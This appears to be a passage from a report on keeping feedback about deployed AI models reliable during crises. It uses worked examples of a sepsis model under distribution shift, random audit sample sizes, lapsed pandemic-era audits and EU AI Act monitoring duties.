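Suppose a model predicts sepsis from whether a patient has a fever. A new virus then changes how likely a patient with a fever is to have sepsis, but the number of patients with a fever stays the same.

| Patients | Model's output | Confidence | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 without fever | No sepsis | 95% | 760 | 660 |
| 200 with fever | Sepsis | 70% | 140 | 40 |
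| All 1,000 | | 90% on average | 900 | 700 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, but average confidence is still 90 percent. An input test finds the same 200 fevers. The threshold method finds the same number of confident outputs, and reweighting changes nothing because the old and new patients look alike. The alternative models' predictions differ as often as before.

A cleverer method would not help. Any rule that uses old labelled data, new inputs and new outputs to decide whether to raise an alarm gets the same data whether or not fever has kept its old meaning, because the unchanged model produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The rule must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both situations. If its false alarm rate is 5 percent, it detects this failure 5 percent of the time.

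Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if they leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for models that return a set of possible answers.

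In practice, a crisis usually changes the inputs too, so a test would detect the change. But the inputs alone don't show what it means. Suppose a model flags every patient with a fever. Before the crisis, 100 of 1,000 patients had sepsis. Of those 100, 80 had a fever, as did 90 of the 900 without sepsis. In the crisis, 310 of 1,000 patients have a fever, up from 170.

| Situation | False alarms | Missed cases | Error rate |
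|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 90 | 20 | 11% |
| Crisis, if a fever is as likely to mean sepsis as before | 164 | 17 | 18% |
| Crisis, if sepsis is more common but causes fever as often as before | 70 | 60 | 13% |

Both explanations fit the 310 fevers perfectly. Under one, the model misses slightly fewer patients than before, and under the other it misses three times as many. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. If the virus instead causes most of the new fevers, both estimates are wrong.

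### Which methods suit the first weeks

Input tests are the quickest to use and can show which inputs have changed. In a pandemic, though, they would probably all raise alarms at once and keep raising them. Like the rise in sepsis alerts in 2020, these alarms would not show whether errors had increased. D3M could also show whether the old data still determine the model's answers. It works best with batches of 100 or more, which a busy hospital could collect quickly, but the hospital must have built it into the model beforehand.

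Confidence-based estimates seem least suitable because they give a precise figure that can stay reassuring while the model fails. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) updates these estimates step by step as the data change gradually. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that the assumption of gradual change fails when the relation between inputs and outcome changes abruptly, as it can in a regime shift.

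Missing inputs can make the confidence-based estimates look even better. The Pennsylvania cancer model predicted a much lower risk of death for patients without recent blood tests, so its predictions of survival would have appeared more confident as tests became scarcer in 2020. Reweighting could correct this only if patients went without tests for the same reasons as before.

D3M may have a similar weakness. In the hospital experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced missing values with averages, which make a patient look typical. Alternative models are likely to agree about typical patients, so if staff stopped taking measurements, disagreement could fall just as the model lost information. The researchers did not test this.

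When a hospital knows how its recording has changed, the best option is to apply the same change to old data. If nurses now chart only abnormal temperatures, an analyst can delete the normal ones from last year's records, run the model again and count the extra errors. Deleting values at random, as Leest and colleagues did in their experiments, would be wrong here because whether nurses chart a temperature depends on its value.

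An alarm from any of these methods is a reason to check some outcomes, but outcomes still need checking when there is no alarm. Li and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample whenever conditions have changed severely. In the example where accuracy fell to 70 percent, checking the outcomes of a few dozen randomly chosen patients would probably reveal the drop, while millions more unlabelled records would not.

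## How can trustworthy feedback be kept going through a crisis?

Overseers can best protect their feedback with a small random audit that they plan and staff before a crisis begins. Every week, software picks a few outputs by lottery, and reviewers check all of them, however busy they are. The standard error of the resulting estimate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

standard error = √(true rate × (1 − true rate) / number of checks)

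In the crisis month with 10,000 outputs and a true error rate of 30 percent, an estimate of the error rate from 50 random checks has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and one from 200 has a standard error of 3.2. The estimate from the 1,550 checks that hurried reviewers chose themselves was off by 20 points.

### What fifty checks can detect

An audit of 50 outputs can detect a large rise in the error rate, though it is too small to measure the rate precisely. Suppose the overseers agree to act if at least 10 of the 50 outputs are wrong. If the error rate were still 10 percent, they would act needlessly in about 2.5 percent of audits. If it had risen to 30 percent, they would act in 96 percent of them. A rise to only 15 percent would lead them to act about 21 percent of the time, so they would need more checks or several weeks of results to detect it reliably.

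Random selection loses its value if reviewers skip some of the selected outputs. Suppose 60 of 200 randomly selected outputs are wrong, and reviewers put off 50 difficult ones, 30 of which are wrong. They find 30 errors in the 150 they check, a rate of 20 percent, while the rate for all 200 is 30 percent. Unless they make an assumption about the 50 unchecked outputs, they can conclude only that between 15 and 40 percent of the 200 are wrong. A team that may run short of time should therefore draw a sample small enough to finish.

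Rare errors require many more checks. For a standard error of one-fifth of the true rate, the number is

checks = 25 × (1 − true rate) / true rate

| True error rate | Checks needed | Chance that 200 checks find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 60 | close to 0% |
| 10% | 225 | close to 0% |
| 1% | about 2,500 | 13% |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 | 82% |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the audit would need more outputs than this system produces in two months. A small audit can still estimate an upper limit for the rate. If 200 random checks find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. That rules out a jump to 5 percent but not a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

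Overseers can estimate an AI system's error rate more precisely with the same number of checks by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and 90 of those errors are among 1,000 outputs in which the model had low confidence. With 400 checks spread evenly over all the outputs, the estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With 200 checks on the low-confidence outputs and 200 on the rest, the standard error is 0.29 points, about what 1,150 evenly spread checks would achieve.

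The analyst then has to weight the results, because each check stands for 5 outputs in the risky group and 45 in the other group. On average, reviewers would find 18 errors in the risky group, representing 90, and 0.22 in the other group, representing 10. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 4.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

In a crisis, errors may turn up where nobody expected them. Suppose 200 new errors all occur in the model's high-confidence outputs. The 200 checks in that group would find about five errors instead of none or one, and the weighted estimate would rise to around 3 percent. Reviewers who had stopped checking this "safe" group to save time would see no change.

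### Large and small surveys in the pandemic

During the pandemic, researchers could test in practice how small, careful samples compared with large, convenient ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

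| Survey | Typical number of responses | Where respondents came from | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a phone number or email address on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

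The smallest survey's 95 percent interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and they missed the official figure. Bradley, Meng and colleagues used Meng's formula to calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated vaccination no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

The official counts could be wrong too, because states sometimes reported vaccinations late. But an error of 10 percent in the counts would not account for a gap of 14 points.

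All three surveys used random selection at some stage. The Census Bureau drew households at random, but only from the 81 percent for which it had a phone number or email address. Facebook drew at random from its own users. Axios-Ipsos started from a nearly complete list of addresses and gave people without internet access a connection and a tablet. An audit of an AI system also has to sample from a complete list of outputs. If the list leaves out the conversations of users who opted out of logging, a random sample can't represent those users.

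Weighting didn't make the larger surveys accurate. Only 14 percent of respondents to a March 2021 wave of the Household Pulse had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. The Census Bureau's weights completely corrected that imbalance, but the survey's vaccination estimate was still far too high. Respondents were probably more likely to be vaccinated than other people of the same education, age and race.

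The bias also grew, from a few points in January to 14 points in one big survey and 17 in the other in May. Users of these surveys would therefore have overestimated both how many people had been vaccinated and how fast the number was rising. The Facebook survey's organisers had advised caution with its absolute figures and meant it for comparisons over time and between places, but those comparisons were also unreliable. In March 2021, its ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, though this improved to 0.78 by May.

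Britain measured infections with a random sample of households. *External review by Patrick Sturgis* reports that the survey began in April 2020 by recontacting people who had taken part in earlier government surveys and had agreed to further contact. It could start within weeks of the first lockdown because the statisticians already had the list of people and their consent.

According to UK government information, participants took a swab test every week for five weeks and then every month for a year, whether or not they felt ill. The survey could therefore detect infections that ordinary testing missed because people had no symptoms or no access to a test. By mid-2022, the Office for National Statistics had analysed more than 9 million swabs and 2.2 million blood samples.

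The survey's direct costs from 2020 to 2023 came to £988.5 million, according to the Office for National Statistics' *FOI Ref*, a reply to a freedom of information request. That is at most about £110 per swab, including blood tests and payments to participants. Most of the money went on detail, such as estimates of infections by region and early signs of new variants. An AI system's overseers can usually manage with much less detail. If checking a patient's chart takes 20 minutes, 50 checks take about 17 hours.

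### Random audits that stopped in 2020

American unemployment insurance already had a random audit when the pandemic began. Every week, states sample the claims they have paid or refused, and separate investigators check whether each decision was right. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary* reports that investigators completed 17,232 audits of payments between July 2019 and March 2020, or 97.5 percent of the sample.

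In March 2020, new unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million a week. The US Department of Labor's *Decrease Unemployment Insurance Improper Payments* (2020) records that states moved all available staff to processing claims, and the audit stopped from April to June. In those three months, states paid out $64.36 billion, about three-quarters of the year's total, compared with $20.45 billion in the nine months that investigators had audited.

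The official error rate for the year was 9.17 percent, based only on the audited months. The Department of Labor's inspector general found that this rate didn't represent the year's spending. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, puts the payments made in error at $8.0 billion. That implies total payments of about $87 billion, so the department seems to have applied the rate from the quiet months to the unaudited quarter as well.

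When the audits resumed, they showed an error rate of 18.71 percent for July 2020 to June 2021, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Updated Data on Improper Payments* (2021). This was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than in a normal year. If the same rate applied in the spring of 2020, the improper payments for the earlier year came to about $14 billion instead of $8 billion. Some of the increase may reflect missing paperwork, because auditors count a payment as improper when they can't confirm it was correct.

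Old software contributed to the problem. The program that drew the samples allowed six digits for the number of weekly benefits paid and nine for the amount in dollars, so it couldn't handle a state that paid a million benefits or a billion dollars in one week. The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 25-20* (2020) instructed such states to suspend sampling until they had updated the software. New claims had risen about thirtyfold, so a trial run at twice the normal volume might not have exposed this weakness.

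Audits of food aid stopped for longer. In spring 2020 Congress lifted the requirement for states to review samples of their cases, and USDA (2023), which runs the programme, could not publish error rates for the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years. In 2022, states overpaid by 9.84 percent and underpaid by 1.7 percent, which USDA links partly to staff vacancy rates as high as 25 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2023) notes that most states kept reviewing cases for internal monitoring, so state officials may have known more about their errors than the public did.

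These audits covered decisions by state agencies, not AI systems, but they show that an established, legally required audit can lapse during a staff shortage. Overseers could make this less likely by keeping the audit small, assigning it to people managers can't move to other work, and allowing only one named person to suspend it.

### Should reviewers see the worst cases first?

The states had a serious reason to stop auditing. People had lost their jobs and needed money, and even with the extra staff, many new claims in Ohio took more than 70 days. Time spent auditing past payments was time not spent processing new claims. A hospital or social media company could similarly argue that its reviewers should spend all their time on the most dangerous cases.

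Reviewers should spend most of their time on urgent work, but a small random audit takes little away from it. In the version of the crisis month where complaints trigger the checks, reviewers find errors in 63 percent of the outputs they examine. If they chose 50 of their 950 checks at random instead, those 50 would uncover about 15 errors rather than 32. Reviewers would miss 17 more of the 3,000 total errors, but they would learn that the true error rate is about 30 percent, not 63. Where hurried reviewers pick easy cases first, random checks would find more errors than the reviewers' own choices do.

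Seventeen missed errors could still be too many if each might kill someone. If so, reviewers can deal with the urgent cases first and audit stored cases a few days later. Charts can be reviewed away from the bedside, so people who can't work on the ward, such as a nurse isolating at home, may be able to do it.

Reviewers can also combine the two tasks. Suppose they examine the 1,500 outputs that look most dangerous and find 900 of them wrong. They then check 50 of the remaining 8,500 at random and find 12 wrong. Each of those 12 stands for 170 outputs, so the estimated total is

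900 + 12 × 170 = 2,940 errors, or 29.4 percent

Urgent cases get attention, and the 50 random checks cover everything else, with a standard error of about 5 points. Adding staff to handle appeals, as YouTube did in 2020, can't replace such checks.

### Alarms on the review rate

An alarm on the review rate is one of the easiest additions to an audit, because it only requires counting outputs and checks. In the normal month, reviewers check about 167 of 333 outputs a day, and chance would typically move that number by about 9. In the crisis month they check about 52 a day, so the alarm would go off on the first day.

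The overall review rate would not show a change in which outputs reviewers choose if the total number of checks stayed the same. Calculating the rate separately for each kind of case helps if the log distinguishes them, as in the earlier example where the review rate for hard outputs fell to 2 percent.

An alarm should also track the number of outputs. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* recommends watching for sudden increases in sepsis alerts, to protect staff from overload and to prompt a check of the model's accuracy. Neither kind of alarm measures errors, so the best response to either is to enlarge the random audit for a while.

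### Data that nobody has to type in

Devices can record some data automatically when staff have no time to write. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) tested this at a Stockholm emergency department. An observer watched 200 measurements of blood pressure, temperature, heart rate and blood oxygen in 50 patients. Staff documented them as usual, while the measuring device sent the same readings to a copy of the record system.

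The automatic record contained 98 percent of the readings, and the manual record contained 95 percent. Automatic readings arrived after an average of 0.6 minutes, compared with 7.7 minutes for manual ones. The shorter delay may matter more than the extra 3 percent, since a sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes could use old values if readings arrive late. The automatic readings were also slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

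The benefit could be larger in a crisis, when staff have less time to type, but the study didn't test this. Staff knew someone was watching, and the researchers left out patients unable to consent, who may have been among the sickest. Nurses on a ward that already used automatic recording reported that technical faults sometimes lost readings, so they wrote values on paper as a precaution.

Automatic recording can't capture a measurement that nobody takes. If a short-staffed ward checks temperatures once a day instead of four times, the record will have a quarter of the usual readings even if the device transmits every one. Most outcome labels also depend on a person's judgement, such as a decision to order a blood culture.

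Records from other organisations can fill some gaps, as tax records did for the Census Bureau in 2020. The unemployment auditors use such records routinely. In the nine months before the suspension, they completed 13 percent of their audits without interviewing the claimant, using agency files and information from former employers, unions and employment agencies instead. Overseers need permission to link the records and a reliable way to match people. The other organisation also has to keep its records up to date through the crisis, and those records have to contain the outcome in question, since a death register, for example, can show whether a patient died but not whether they had sepsis.

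### Checking stored cases later

If reviewers can't keep up, the system can store cases for them to check later. Each record should include the exact inputs the model received, its output, the model version, and what people did next. After the crisis, reviewers can check a random sample of the stored cases to estimate the error rate for the months that nobody checked. Checking a random 200 of the 8,450 unchecked outputs from the crisis month would show that about a third were wrong.

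This comes too late to protect people from those errors, but it could identify those who still need help, such as a patient whose cancer the model missed. It would also show how far the reviewers' choices had biased the dashboard, which would help in the next crisis.

Some evidence disappears in the meantime. Nobody can go back and take a blood sample that was missed last spring, and a witness may forget what happened. Privacy rules may also require a company to delete conversations after a set time. Even when cases are stored, there is no guarantee that anyone will go back to them. US officials told states that had more claims than the software could handle to keep their weekly files so that they could draw the missing samples later. But the Office of Management and Budget reported at the end of 2021 that there were no data for the middle of 2020, so the missing quarter was apparently never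 filled in.

### When to restrict or pause a model

In a crisis, people may argue for weeks about whether feedback is strong enough evidence to act on, so overseers can agree on the rules beforehand. For example, they could limit a system to low-risk uses whenever at least 10 of the 50 weekly audit checks find errors. They also need a rule for missing evidence, because otherwise a failing system could keep running for months while nobody has time to check it. If reviewers complete fewer than 40 of the 50 checks, the same limit could apply until they catch up.

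Pausing a model also has drawbacks. After the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, for example, nurses had no alerts to answer. A hospital that turns a model off completely can't tell when it is safe to turn it back on. It will also miss any patients that the model would have caught but staff overlook, so the rule should take into account how well staff manage without the model.

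One solution is to run the model silently, so that it keeps scoring patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Reviewers later compare a random sample of the scores with what happened to the patients. This also removes a distortion from the data, because a score that doctors don't see can't change a patient's treatment.

Silent running is less informative for an AI agent. If the agent only proposes a command and nobody executes it, reviewers can judge whether the command looks sensible, but they can't observe all of its consequences. They could run the command on a copy of the system, but the copy may not behave like the live system under unusual load.

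Overseers may want to replace or adjust a failing model instead of pausing it, but a hasty change can reduce accuracy. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a common adjustment that recalculates an image classifier's internal averages from incoming images. It worked well on a mixed stream of images. When images of the same kind arrived together, as similar patients might in an epidemic, the adjusted model's accuracy fell to 22.6 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the unadjusted model. A procedure that used a few labels to choose between versions of the model for each batch reached 51.3 percent accuracy.

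Very few labels can be enough for such a choice. In another of their experiments, always using an altered version of a model lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Using it only in batches where it made fewer errors than the original on three checked images raised accuracy on the other images by 1.8 points. The researchers picked the images on which the two versions' predictions differed most, because images on which they agree don't show which is better. This method needs few labels to compare two models, but it doesn't measure either model's overall error rate.

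Biased checks can make the wrong choice more likely as they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues' calculation implies that

chance of choosing the worse model = Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ)

where m is the number of checks, Δ is the better model's true lead in accuracy, b is the bias in the checks, σ measures how much the difference between the models varies from case to case, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the lead is 5 percentage points and σ is 0.5. With unbiased checks, the chance of choosing the worse model is 16 percent after 100 checks and less than 0.1 percent after 1,000. If reviewers' choice of cases favours the worse model by 8 points, the chance is 73 percent after 100 checks and 97 percent after 1,000.

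### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include AI used in certain medical devices and in some decisions about people's access to services. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must follow a written monitoring plan and may get the data from organisations that use the system or from other sources.

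The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as they have established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The general limit is 15 days, with shorter limits for some cases, such as two days for a widespread infringement. The 15 days begin when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so they don't begin if a hospital is too busy to notice that its model is missing septic patients.

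These duties have little practical force yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what those systems must achieve. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as certain credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems weren't ready.

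The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which have applied since 2 August 2026, but a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will generally fall outside the Act unless their developers significantly change the design, so a hospital could use an old model through the next pandemic without these monitoring duties applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

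Dolin and colleagues report that US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical software emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Few registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, so this emphasis seems to have had a limited effect on what companies do.

Article 72 does not set a minimum number of checks, require any of them to be random, or specify what a provider should do if hospitals stop supplying data in an emergency. The Commission could address these gaps in its guidance on monitoring plans, which is due by 2 September 2027 and will include a template. In the template, the Commission could ask each provider how many random checks it will maintain during staff shortages, who will do them, and what will happen to the system if the checks stop.
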